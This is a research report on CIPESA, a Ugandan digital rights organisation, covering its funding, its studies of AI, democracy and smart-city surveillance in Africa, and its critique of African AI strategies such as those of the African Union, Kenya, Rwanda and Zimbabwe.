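# CIPESA's research and advocacy on AI regulation in Africa

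## What CIPESA is and the African AI rules it responds to

The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) is a digital rights organisation in Kampala, Uganda. It studies how African governments use and regulate information and communication technology (ICT) and presses them to protect privacy, free expression and equal access. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. African governments already use AI in public services and surveillance, but most of their policy documents on it are strategies, which nobody can enforce in court. Much of CIPESA's advocacy on AI calls for adding enforceable duties.

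### Origins, funding and reach

CIPESA's *Our Vision* traces the organisation's history to 2004, when the Department for International Development, then Britain's aid ministry, funded an initiative on access to ICT in Africa. A report for the department had found that a lack of easy, affordable and timely information was keeping Africans out of ICT policy-making. CIPESA was one of the two centres that came out of the initiative.

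CIPESA's name refers only to East and Southern Africa, but it now works across the continent and has staff in Uganda, Kenya and Cameroon, according to *General Purposes*, the Mott Foundation's record of a $200,000 grant for 2026–27. Its executive director, Wairagala Wakabi, holds a doctorate in informatics and, according to CIPESA, has worked there since 2006.

CIPESA receives grants and, since 2019, has also made small grants to other groups through its Africa Digital Rights Fund (ADRF). Kalemera's *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits* lists the Skoll, Ford and Wellspring foundations as backers of one round, and the Swedish and German aid agencies, the Hewlett Foundation and the Open Society Foundations among the fund's earlier backers. That round was an emergency measure after the United States suspended and then ended its funding for many African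 organisations. Wakabi said that "anchor institutions such as CIPESA have lost funding" too, but did not give an amount. American money made up between 20% and 60% of the annual budgets of the groups that answered a survey used to guide the awards.

All of these funders are American or European. This is an awkward position for an organisation that argues for African control over AI, though the survey suggests it is a common one.

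The only figures for CIPESA's reach are its own. CIPESA says it reached 21.8 million people in 2025 but doesn't explain what counts as reaching someone. It also says it has produced more than 100 research reports and policy briefs since 2023. The figures for the fund are easier to interpret. CIPESA's *Turning Digital Transformation into Rights-Respecting Governance* reports that the fund has paid a total of $1.3 million to 67 organisations in 24 countries.

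### How CIPESA works

CIPESA trains officials and judges and takes part in court cases. As a co-petitioner, it has twice helped overturn parts of Uganda's Computer Misuse Act. But the cases it lists concern online speech and internet shutdowns. On AI, it relies mainly on research, written submissions, meetings and coalitions.

CIPESA's best-known research is *State of Internet Freedom in Africa*, a report it has published every year since 2014. The 2025 edition covers AI and democracy in 14 countries, and CADE summarises it in *2025 State of Internet Freedom in Africa report is out*.

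CIPESA (2026) lists several of its submissions on AI, which tell governments or international bodies what it wants in a law, a strategy or a set of guidelines. In March 2026 it wrote to the taskforce preparing Uganda's strategy on AI and emerging technologies. It asked for compulsory human rights impact assessments of high-risk systems (those whose errors or misuse could seriously harm people), openness about how algorithms work, local data, and a real role for civil society in the drafting. In the same month it wrote to the World Health Organization's African office, which was consulting on a digital health strategy for 2028–2033. It argued that developers have trained most of the AI systems in African healthcare on data from elsewhere, so the systems may misdiagnose African patients, and it asked for a binding standard that their results be explainable. CIPESA also commented on Kenya's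 draft AI rules in 2026.

CIPESA's main meeting is the annual Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, which took place in Mauritius from 28 September to 1 October 2026 with AI among its themes. CIPESA counts more than 10,000 participants over the first 12 editions, a total that presumably includes many people more than once.

CIPESA also holds smaller, more practical meetings, such as a masterclass on AI at the 2026 conference of the Pan African Lawyers Union in Cairo. It ran the masterclass with the African Legal Information Institute, which provides access to primary legal sources. In one exercise, according to CIPESA, lawyers examined an AI-written legal opinion containing invented authorities. The organisers mainly argued that lawyers should not wait for AI legislation, because existing laws, including data protection laws, already regulate much of what AI systems do. CIPESA also takes part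 in events run by others, and moderated a session on Africa's readiness for AI at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* reports that the speakers called for compulsory public interest impact assessments and regional coalitions.

CIPESA belongs to several such coalitions. It has been a member of the Global Network Initiative since 2018, according to the initiative's *CIPESA*. The initiative brings together technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. CIPESA was also part of a coalition that issued a joint statement on AI in July 2026.

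### Strategies, policies and laws

Governments use the terms "AI strategy", "AI policy" and "AI law" loosely, but the differences matter for everything CIPESA asks for. An AI strategy sets goals and a programme, such as training a certain number of people, building a data centre or focusing on priority sectors. A government that ignores its own strategy may face embarrassment. An AI policy sets principles and assigns roles, for example by naming the ministry in charge. Only an AI law creates duties that a regulator or court can enforce, and a company or ministry that breaks it may face a fine, an order to stop or a claim for compensation.

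Impact assessments show how much depends on this. An impact assessment is a study of the harm a system could do, and it is most useful before the system goes into use. Two kinds recur in CIPESA's work:

- **A data protection impact assessment** examines the risks that a use of personal data poses to people. Suppose a ministry plans to let software decide who receives a cash benefit. The assessor would ask which records the software reads, whether it needs them all, who can see them and what happens if they leak.
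- **A human rights impact assessment** covers rights in general, such as equality, expression and privacy. For the same software, the assessor would also ask whether it wrongly rejects some groups more often than others, and whether a rejected applicant has anywhere to appeal.

In a strategy, either one is a recommendation. A law can make it a condition of using the system at all.

Where a country has no AI law, data protection law is usually the nearest substitute. Software that assesses people nearly always requires data about them, such as a face, a location or a payment history. A data protection law applies to the handling of such data whatever the technology, so it covers the AI system without mentioning AI. There is also usually a regulator to enforce it. In Kenya, for example, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019.

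In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori note that some African data protection laws restrict automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They also note that authorities in Senegal and Morocco have taken administrative action against facial recognition, but they found little other AI-specific enforcement.

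Data protection law is an incomplete substitute for AI regulation. A model that gives farmers bad advice because it was trained on data about foreign soils may involve no personal data. A lender's software can handle every record lawfully and still reject women more often than men with the same income. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says that people need legal protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination as well as data protection.

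### The Continental AI Strategy

That document is the main continental text on AI. The African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, had been working towards it since 2019, when a committee on communications asked member states to form a working group on AI. Online consultations followed in April 2024. The AU's Executive Council, which represents all the member states, adopted the strategy at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July 2024.

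It has five focus areas: gaining economic and social benefits from AI, reducing its risks, building capacity (electricity, computing power, data and skills), cooperating within Africa and beyond, and raising investment. A later chapter adds a sixth, governance and regulation. The programme has fifteen action areas, the first of which is AI governance.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members are supposed to create governance frameworks, write national strategies and find money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, also mentions a planned African AI readiness index to track progress.

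The document uses strong language on rights. It says AI systems in Africa "will always uphold human dignity" and respect the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It rules out discrimination on many grounds, including sex, ethnic origin, disability, language and political opinion, and names unlawful surveillance and election manipulation as threats to democracy. Yet the chapter on public services recommends AI for uses including policing and crime prevention without saying which police uses would be unacceptable, which is a serious omission for an organisation concerned with surveillance.

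The approach to regulation is gradual. Governments should start by enforcing and amending the laws they have, and the African Union lists nine kinds, including data protection, consumer protection, competition and access to information. Next they should look for gaps, such as standards for buying AI systems with public money. After that come national strategies drawn up through open consultation, impact assessments with independent review, and continuing research led by Africans. The more specific proposals come in the list of actions at the end of the chapter:

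- independent institutions that oversee the use of AI and give people a remedy when it violates their rights
- public registers of the AI systems in use, with the groups affected, any incidents and instructions for complaining
- a regional ethics board to review plans for new large-scale systems

Much of this list matches CIPESA's own positions, but the strategy binds no state. In APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, a participant in a course that spent five days assessing the text calls it a "high-level, non-binding document". The AU leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out to the member states, which are to do so through up to 55 national AI strategies. Those would be unenforceable too, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm could not sue under the AU strategy or a national one.

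Advocates can still use the strategy to ask a ministry why its draft falls short of what its own government's representatives approved, because every member state has a seat on the body that adopted it. CIPESA does something similar in its comments on Kenya's draft guidance, where it cites the strategy and two older AU texts.

### The Malabo Convention and the Data Policy Framework

The Malabo Convention is the only one of the three that can bind a state, because it is a treaty. The AU adopted it in 2014 to set common rules on personal data protection, electronic commerce and cyber security. States were slow to ratify it, so it did not come into force until 8 June 2023. It binds only the states that have ratified it.

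The 2022 AU Data Policy Framework is guidance for countries on managing data. It tries to reconcile two competing aims, protecting people's data and opening up enough data for business, research and AI. In 2025, Lesotho and Liberia validated national data governance policies that put the framework into practice. CIPESA gave both governments technical support and says it is now applying the same model to AI.

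### How many countries have an AI strategy

About twenty African countries now have a national AI strategy or policy, though the number may be somewhat higher. The most recent total, 19, comes from Digital Watch's report of the 2025 session that CIPESA moderated. CIPESA reported in June 2026 that Zimbabwe had since adopted a strategy for 2026–2030, while Uganda's taskforce was still collecting comments that March.

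Published counts of African countries with AI strategies differ by more than the passage of time would explain. CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, written after a summit in Kigali in April 2025, names 11 countries with strategies and says that at least eight more were preparing one. Together these make 19, which matches the higher published count, so that count may include drafts, although the match could be a coincidence.

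Sources also label the documents differently. Akana and King'ori named six countries with strategies and listed Rwanda separately as the only one with a policy, whereas CIPESA counted Rwanda among the countries with strategies. CIPESA's list also omits Benin, which Akana and King'ori include. A count can therefore vary with the date, how drafts are treated and whether policies are included, even for the same countries.

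## What CIPESA's research found about AI, democracy and surveillance

CIPESA's case for binding AI laws rests largely on a study of 14 countries that it published in September 2025. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), subtitled *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Africa*, covers Egypt and Tunisia in the north of the continent, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal and Cameroon in the west and centre, Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda in the east, and Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Namibia and South Africa in the south. It addresses four questions:

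- What value does AI have for digital rights and civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and criticise those in power?
- What risks do the design, use and governance of AI pose to them?
- What is the state of AI regulation in Africa?
- What steps would make AI governance effective, participatory and centred on human rights?

The researchers reviewed reports, official documents and press coverage for each country. They compared national laws and policies with one another and with human rights standards. They also interviewed people from government, companies, universities, the media and civil society, whom they chose for what they knew rather than at random.

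### Where AI helps

Several of the tools in the study make official information easier to use. In Kenya, Machakos County has Sauti ya Bajeti ("a voice of the budget"), a platform where residents can ask about county spending and track it in real time. Nigerians can ask Bimi, a chatbot from the civic group BudgIT, about government data, and Zimbabweans can ask Hanzi, a WhatsApp chatbot, about parliamentary proceedings. Before Senegal's 2024 presidential election, the Jangat app let voters compare the candidates' manifestos by theme.

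Fact-checkers also use AI. During Ghana's 2024 elections, a coalition of fact-checking groups monitored social media with AI tools from the organisation Full Fact and reached voters through text alerts and WhatsApp chatbots in 45 local languages.

Most large AI models work poorly in African languages because little text in those languages is available for training. Developers in several of the countries have therefore built their own language tools. TUNBERT is a model for Tunisian Arabic, Khaya translates Ghanaian languages including Twi and Dagbani, and Lelapa AI designed InkubaLM for African languages with little data. In Uganda, people can describe problems with public hospitals or the police in their own language, and software from Sunbird AI transcribes their words and translates them into English for analysis.

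Governments mostly use AI for administration. The tax authorities in Tunisia and Uganda use it to look for fraud. According to CIPESA, South Africa's revenue service reportedly uses AI products to make 75% of its assessments, though the source for that figure is a blog post by Microsoft, which sells such products.

CIPESA usually describes what a tool is meant to do, and only occasionally reports how many people use it or whether it changed anything. So there is good evidence that Africans are building useful civic tools, but little that these tools have strengthened democracy.

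### Where AI does harm

The best-documented case of political manipulation comes from Rwanda, where at least 464 pro-government accounts used ChatGPT and similar tools to produce about 650,000 messages for the social network X. The messages gave an impression of popular support and crowded out critics.

Most of the other cases are single deepfakes, meaning realistic fake video or audio made with AI. In one deepfake before South Africa's 2024 elections, Donald Trump appeared to endorse the MK Party. In another, which circulated in Namibia that November, Joe Biden appeared to back the ruling party's presidential candidate. In February 2025, a senior official in Kenya's foreign ministry shared a fake CNN clip about the country's role in peace diplomacy, which shows that governments can spread deepfakes too.

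The long list includes fakes that have little to do with elections, such as a fake cure for hypertension and a hoax about Bill Gates and "maggot milk". CIPESA also says monitors counted more than 50 disinformation campaigns around municipal elections in Cameroon in 2024, but the footnote cites a declaration dated June 2023, which can't be the source. It calls such content a "pervasive and critical threat" to elections but doesn't estimate how many voters saw or believed any of the fakes. The examples show only that political fakes are now common enough to find in most of the countries.

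On surveillance, the study covers facial recognition cameras, biometric identity systems and phone spyware. Zimbabwe, for example, agreed to give the Chinese companies CloudWalk and Hikvision biometric data for training facial recognition systems. The study also covers Rwanda's use of the spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents. Pegasus gives an operator access to a phone, but CIPESA doesn't explain how it involves AI.

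CIPESA's study presents some technologies as both benefits and threats. The chapter on the value of AI lists facial recognition cameras in Egypt and Kenya and predictive policing in Rwanda among the ways governments are modernising. Later, CIPESA describes facial recognition cameras as a threat to privacy and protest. Both descriptions could be right, since the same camera can be used to control traffic and to identify protesters. But the study doesn't offer a test for distinguishing acceptable uses from unacceptable ones until its recommendations.

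CIPESA argues that AI systems trained on foreign data will discriminate against women, rural people and ethnic minorities when used to make decisions about credit, healthcare or welfare. The argument is plausible, because a model makes more mistakes about people who are rare in its training data, and CIPESA cites an estimate that only 2.8% of the world's computer vision training datasets use African faces. But it doesn't name an African lender or ministry whose software produced a biased result. It describes a South African product that uses phone records to score people's creditworthiness, but presents it as a benefit because it could help people without a credit history to borrow. An audit could check whether the product treats men and women alike, but nobody in the study appears to have done one.

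The evidence on content moderation is more concrete. During the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, Ethiopia, social media platforms failed to detect genocidal content in local languages, partly because Facebook's moderation hub in Nairobi had too few speakers of Tigrinya and Amharic. In Kenya, automated systems took down legitimate political posts and satire. Both errors occurred because the systems couldn't process the language or context correctly.

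People also do much of the work behind these systems. Moderators and data workers in Nairobi, Gulu and Accra earn less than $1.50 an hour, according to CIPESA, and some spend their days looking at traumatic material. Kenyan workers have formed a Data Labelers Association to demand fair pay and mental health support.

### The legal gap

None of the 14 countries had a comprehensive AI law in September 2025. Most relied on data protection laws, though Mozambique and Namibia had none. These laws can be effective, as when Kenya's High Court ruled against the biometric data company Worldcoin. But CIPESA finds them too general about who is liable for an automated decision and how it must be explained.

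Enforcement is also weak. CIPESA found that regulators generally lack the money, staff and technical skill to audit a complex AI system, and the political independence to act against powerful ministries or companies. The lack of independence is harder to fix with training or a bigger budget. In Nigeria and South Africa, several public bodies have overlapping roles, so it may be unclear which one should act on a complaint.

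Consultation varies between countries. South Africa, Kenya, Senegal and Nigeria have held fairly structured discussions with civil society, universities and companies. In Zimbabwe and Uganda, the state has dominated the process. CIPESA believes that even where officials consult, local groups have limited influence on the final text, while foreign donors and technology companies often have a good deal.

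### What CIPESA recommends

Most of the important recommendations are for governments. CIPESA wants each government to pass a comprehensive AI law that covers transparency, human oversight, liability and redress. The law should require human rights impact assessments for all high-risk systems, and the results should be published. Governments should also disclose which AI systems they buy and fund independent bodies that can audit the systems and investigate complaints.

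CIPESA would ban or nearly ban three practices: social scoring, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits, and police use of live facial recognition without judicial oversight. It warns African governments against copying laws from other regions, yet the European Union's AI Act restricts all three in similar terms. The restrictions may still suit Africa, but CIPESA doesn't say how an African version should differ.

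The other recommendations are less specific:

- Companies should disclose the sources of their training data, submit high-impact systems to independent audits, label AI-generated content and respond promptly to reports of harm from Africa.
- Civil society groups should document abuses, campaign for legal protection and challenge discriminatory systems in court.
- Newsrooms should adopt rules on generative AI and train journalists to investigate AI as well as use it.
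- Universities should study the effects of AI in African settings and build open datasets in African languages.
- Members of the public should take part in policy-making, use secure communication tools and report abuse.

CIPESA's proposed ban on "manipulative deepfakes" could be used against political satire. CIPESA describes with approval how Kenyan protesters used AI-generated images to ridicule politicians, but a government that dislikes such images could call them manipulative. CIPESA knows this risk well, having fought Uganda's Computer Misuse Act in court over restrictions on online speech. Yet its study includes neither the narrow definition nor the exception for satire that such a ban would need.

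### How far the evidence goes

The study's design suits its first task, which is to learn what is happening. A researcher who knows a country can find an obscure chatbot, read a draft policy and ask an informed official about both. Few African governments publish data on the subject, so this approach is probably the best place to start.

The study is much less suited to measuring anything. CIPESA doesn't state how many people it interviewed, how they were spread across the 14 countries or what they were asked. The footnotes name three interviewees, all of whom spoke to the researchers in Cape Town. Others may have asked for anonymity, since the researchers promised confidentiality, but CIPESA could still have published a total. It also calls its reading of the literature a "systematic review", which usually means one with published search terms and rules for including sources, but the study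 includes neither.

These omissions matter most for general claims. Researchers who pick people and documents for their relevance to AI and rights will find examples of AI affecting rights, but they can't calculate what share of government AI systems is harmful or tell whether harm is more common in Uganda than in Ghana.

CIPESA also asserts that AI surveillance has a chilling effect across the continent, meaning that people avoid lawful speech or protest because they fear the consequences. Its main support is a 2023 qualitative study of state surveillance in Uganda and Zimbabwe. People in those countries censored themselves, avoided contacts they believed were under surveillance and lost trust in one another. This is serious evidence that fear of the state changes behaviour there, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of informers, phone tapping or arrests, and it can't be extended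 to twelve other countries. A stronger test would compare attendance at protests, or people's willingness to attend, before and after cameras arrived, and in places with and without them.

CIPESA's summary states the conclusions even more firmly. In *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report*, Nanfuka describes the political environment as "a crucial determinant of AI's trajectory", with strong democracies generally getting better results. But the researchers only set each country's scores for freedom and governance beside its AI activity. They didn't measure results, so the link between democracy and better results is a reasonable hypothesis.

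The finding that no country had an AI law doesn't depend on any of this. Anyone can check it against the statute books, and one counterexample would disprove it. CIPESA's call for legislation also depends most directly on this finding.

### The smart-city surveillance report

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, a report from March 2026, covers surveillance in more depth. The Institute of Development Studies in Britain published it, but CIPESA's director, Wairagala Wakabi, edited it with Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher. The contributors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the Open Society Foundation, which has also supported CIPESA's grant-making, funded the report.

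The researchers mapped public surveillance systems that recognise faces or vehicle number plates in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They estimated that these governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built systems. Nigeria had spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million.

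The total of just over $2 billion is a rough minimum. According to a footnote in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. The missing figures also help explain iAfrica's reported average of $240 million per country, which fits the total only if nine countries share it.

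Chinese companies supplied equipment to all 11 countries, according to the South China Morning Post. They typically sell a complete package of cameras, software, a control centre, training and maintenance, often with a loan from a Chinese state-linked bank. Wakabi argues in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that this makes the systems affordable at first but leaves governments dependent on the supplier for upgrades and repairs. The arrangement also keeps parliaments and the public from learning how the systems work or who can see the data.

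Governments justify buying the cameras as tools against crime and terrorism and as a way to manage fast-growing cities. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) attributes the purchases to availability and cost, and to a belief that the technology can fill gaps in infrastructure and deal with local security threats. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* notes that smart-city projects can also include traffic management. A purchase alone does not prove repression. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, an older review from the Institute of Development Studies, stresses that sales figures do not show how the equipment is used, because it has both legitimate and authoritarian purposes.

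Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, but he objects to watching everyone else as well. The researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced serious crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries.

The lack of evidence that cameras work doesn't prove that they fail. Settling the question would require comparing crime in similar districts with and without cameras over several years, and governments hold most of the data. But under human rights law, a state that interferes with privacy has to show that the interference has a legal basis, is necessary for a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. A government that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and can't point to a measured benefit is in a weak position, even if a benefit exists.

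The evidence of political misuse varies by country, as does the confidence with which people describe it. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. This suggests political targeting, but those areas could also be crowded or have more crime, and a comparison with similar districts that favour the ruling party would help. On Zimbabwe, IPS reports that government critics fear facial recognition is being used to target them. Wakabi goes further in the interview with CIVICUS, saying that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe are using it to identify and monitor activists and protesters, even after protests have ended. Fear alone may keep people at home, but a court or parliament would want documented cases of authorities using the technology in this way.

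Accounts of Senegal and Zambia differ in a similar way. IPS reports that the two countries have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenge, while Wakabi describes their terrorism threat as relatively low. Wakabi's description is easier to defend and still raises the question of why the two countries bought so much equipment.

Democracy has not kept Mauritius from spending heavily on surveillance. CIPESA calls the country Africa's most stable democracy and chose it to host its 2026 forum partly for that reason. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people and has spent roughly $350 per person on smart-city surveillance, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. High spending doesn't show that a government abuses its cameras, but a later government would inherit the system.

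The report's remedies are more detailed than those in CIPESA's 2025 study. According to Biometric Update, they include a dedicated law on surveillance of public spaces that would define the permitted uses, limit how long suppliers can keep data and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring. The editors also want independent oversight, open procurement and accessible redress for people affected by errors or abuse. Wakabi adds that exporting countries and donors should control the sale and financing of these tools more strictly. Such controls may be the more promising option where a government benefits from having no rules, but they depend on China, the main supplier and lender, agreeing to limit its own exports.

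### Digital public infrastructure and AI

CIPESA's next annual study moved from AI to digital public infrastructure, which supplies much of AI's data. This infrastructure consists of shared systems for identification, payments and data exchange, on which many public services can run. *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* announces a study of its effects on rights and democratic participation in 11 countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Tunisia, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. CIPESA argues that earlier work concentrated on technical design, efficiency and service delivery, and that safeguards should come before these systems become entrenched.

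The announcement contains no findings about AI, so the study is only indirectly relevant, through what happens before an algorithm makes a decision. If an identity number links a person's health, tax and payment records, a ministry can feed them into software that sets a health insurance premium or flags a suspected fraud. An error in one record can then affect several services. CIPESA makes this connection itself in its 2026 comments on Kenya's draft guidance, and asks for impact assessments, published methods and human review when such systems make automated assessments.

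National identity databases can also aid surveillance, because they may hold a labelled photograph of most adults, which a camera operator needs to match a face to a name. Seven of the 11 countries in the 2026 study also appear in the smart-city report: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. In those countries, rules on police searches of the identity database could matter as much as rules on the cameras.

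## Why CIPESA doubts that AI strategies will be carried out

CIPESA's 2025 study found that none of the 14 countries it examined had a comprehensive AI law. In *Rethinking Africa's Approach to the Politics of AI Governance and Regulation*, an essay CIPESA published in 2026, Paul Kimumwe argues that governments may also never carry out the strategies and policies they already have. He relies mostly on older African treaties and on the early history of AI strategies in Kenya, Rwanda and Ethiopia.

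### How a strategy fails

Kimumwe regards the adoption of a text as only the first step in a long process. He gives four reasons why the later steps often fail:

1. Drafters copy models from richer countries. The wording may be progressive, but it can clash with local conditions and norms, and governments then resist it.
2. Officials consult too few people outside government, so the text doesn't address real needs.
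3. Governments adopt the text without deciding who will pay for it. Kimumwe takes this as a sign that political leaders lack the will to act.
4. Several ministries and agencies share the work, and their priorities may conflict.

Yilma and Mutung’u also say, in *AI regulation in Africa*, that African AI strategies often follow the European Union's approach and that regulation should start from African realities. But Kimumwe's own example is a poor fit for the argument about copying. He points out that at least nine countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, expressed strong reservations about parts of the Maputo Protocol on women's rights, which is an African Union treaty. Governments evidently resist African texts too, so writing AI rules in Africa would not guarantee that anyone applies them.

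Kenya is a difficult case for Kimumwe's expectation that real participation will win government funding. Officials there conducted interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings and an online survey, according to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). United Disabled Persons of Kenya was among the groups that convened the town halls. CIPESA itself found the discussions in Kenya fairly structured, yet Kenya is also Kimumwe's main example of a strategy without funding.

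### The Malabo Convention as a precedent

Kimumwe's main historical example is the Malabo Convention, which took almost nine years to come into force. He counts 16 states that have ratified it and 40 African countries that have data protection laws. At least 24 countries therefore have such laws but have not ratified the convention. He adds that the AU's protocol on the rights of people with disabilities, adopted in January 2018, took six years to come into force.

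Kimumwe sees the gap between 16 ratifications and 40 national data protection laws as evidence of a disconnect between national reforms and continental commitments. A more hopeful reading is that governments can adopt much of the substance of a continental text without ratifying it, since nearly three-quarters of the AU's 55 members have passed such laws. Some may have done so because of the convention, though the counts aren't evidence of that.

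The comparison with AI is also loose, because the Continental AI Strategy needs no ratification and so can't stall waiting for it. National data protection laws are a closer parallel, and Kimumwe's evidence about them is more worrying. He says the regulators responsible for these laws often have no clear source of funding and answer to political appointees rather than to parliament.

The AU's texts have at least become easier to check. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes a shift since 2017 from grand proclamations about AI to precise directives for sectors such as education, farming and health. It also notes that only 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, which would limit what even a well-funded ministry could achieve by 2030.

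### Who was supposed to pay for Kenya's strategy

Kenya is unusual in having put a price on its AI strategy. *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget* (Kimani, 2025) reports that the government launched the strategy on 27 March 2025 (Kimumwe says May) and needed at least KSh 152 billion to carry it out by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. That is about $1.2 billion, or an average of KSh 30.4 billion a year over five years. Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for the strategy in the 2026/27 national budget. He reports that the whole ICT sector received KSh 8.6 billion, or 28% of the strategy's average annual cost.

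By contrast, CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* reports that the government has "fully committed" to the strategy and allocated the entire KSh 152 billion. CIPIT is a Kenyan research centre on technology law, and some of its staff worked on the strategy. The paper's source is a news report about AI training for civil servants, and the paper probably mistakes a cost estimate for a budget. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes financing the sum as a challenge that the government has not yet fully resolved.

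The strategy may still be getting some money from the ICT budget, even though it has no budget line of its own. Kimumwe says the KSh 8.6 billion will mainly pay for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online, and the strategy's first flagship project is a national broadband programme.

The government also never planned to pay the full cost itself. It intends to use public-private partnerships and to offer incentives to pension funds and to Kenyan and foreign private investors. It also plans a public innovation fund that would draw on the National Research Fund. The strategy's investment plan doesn't divide the cost among these sources, so nobody can tell how much of the KSh 30.4 billion should have appeared in the 2026/27 budget. A list naming the funder of each flagship project would make this clear.

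Foreign money already supports much of Kenya's work on AI. The European Union and Germany paid for the production of the country's AI strategy, and the International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. More may follow, since allAfrica's *Kenya Eyes UAE's $1 Billion Ai Initiative* (2025) names Kenya as a possible beneficiary of a new United Arab Emirates fund. The Kenyan government acknowledges in its strategy that reliance on foreign funding may limit the autonomy of local AI projects.

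The *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2026) schedules construction of a first AI data centre, in Baringo, for 2026–2027 and a second, in Nairobi, for 2028–2030. The Baringo centre will be an early test of Kimumwe's doubts, which will look justified if nobody has paid for it by the end of 2027. A private investor could still prove him wrong by funding it, even if the national budget allocates nothing.

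### Who is in charge in Rwanda

Kimumwe's point about divided authority rests on Rwanda and Ethiopia. As he describes it, Rwanda's AI policy gives duties to three bodies:

- The Responsible AI Office, under the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, puts the policy into practice.
- The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority writes the guidelines and principles for ethical AI.
- The National Cyber Security Authority checks that AI systems comply with data protection rules.

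If a Rwandan hospital bought diagnostic software that leaked patients' records and misread their scans, the cyber security authority would deal with the leak. The misread scans could fall to the AI office, the utilities regulator or the health ministry, and each could leave the problem to the others.

Ethiopia divides the work further. Its AI institute coordinates and develops standards, a ministry oversees policy, and the communications authority, the health ministry and the National Bank each cover their own sector.

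Shared duties can work, and Kimumwe accepts that they can make a policy more cohesive and legitimate. Vellum's *The AI Scramble* notes that Britain deliberately relies on its existing sector regulators instead of a single AI regulator. A health regulator probably knows more about scans than a new AI agency would, and a minister could control a single agency more easily than several. But the arrangement only works if someone decides which body takes a complaint and each body has enough money and staff.

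Kimumwe gives no example of the split causing problems in Rwanda or Ethiopia, so this part of his argument is a forecast. Better evidence comes from Kenya, where the government's roadmap describes several bodies working independently on AI, with inconsistent and inefficient results.

Kimumwe dates Rwanda's policy to 2019 and calls it the first in Africa, but another CIPESA text dates it to 2023. If the later date is right, Ghana's strategy of October 2022 is the earliest on his list. The date also affects his argument, because seven years would be long enough to judge how well the three bodies work together, but three might not be.

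### Zimbabwe's strategy

CIPESA has also reviewed one strategy in more detail, the plan that Zimbabwe adopted for 2026–2030. The plan has six pillars: skills, infrastructure, the use of AI in services, governance, research and international cooperation. In *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy: Policy Lessons for Africa*, Edrine Wanyama considers these pillars a practical path that other countries could learn from. Wanyama also welcomes the plan's fit with the AU strategy and its aim of building local data infrastructure rather than depending on foreign storage. The plan bases AI governance partly on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of shared humanity.

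Zimbabwe scored 0 in a 2024 global index of responsible AI governance. Wanyama argues that its AI strategy falls short of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and needs clearer rules on data security, algorithmic bias and institutional accountability. These gaps are more serious because the country has already bought "smart city" surveillance systems with no clear accountability.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Zimbabwe's cabinet approved the strategy only in October 2025, as iAfrica reported, so the score describes the country's starting point and not the plan. The comparison with UNESCO's recommendation is also open to dispute. UNESCO supported the drafting, and according to Digital Watch's *Zimbabwe advances AI national strategy with UNESCO support*, the process was in line with the recommendation. UNESCO isn't the best judge of a text it helped with, but Wanyama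 doesn't identify a passage that conflicts with the recommendation.

African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* is more specific about what could stop the plan from working. It points out that no law gives the planned National Digital Regulatory Committee any powers, so the committee can't regulate. It also asks for a published list of references, because South Africa had to withdraw its draft AI policy in April 2026 after reports that AI had invented several of its citations. It considers Zimbabwe's process, which included three regional consultations, among the more open on the continent, whereas CIPESA's 2025 study found that the state dominated such discussions there.

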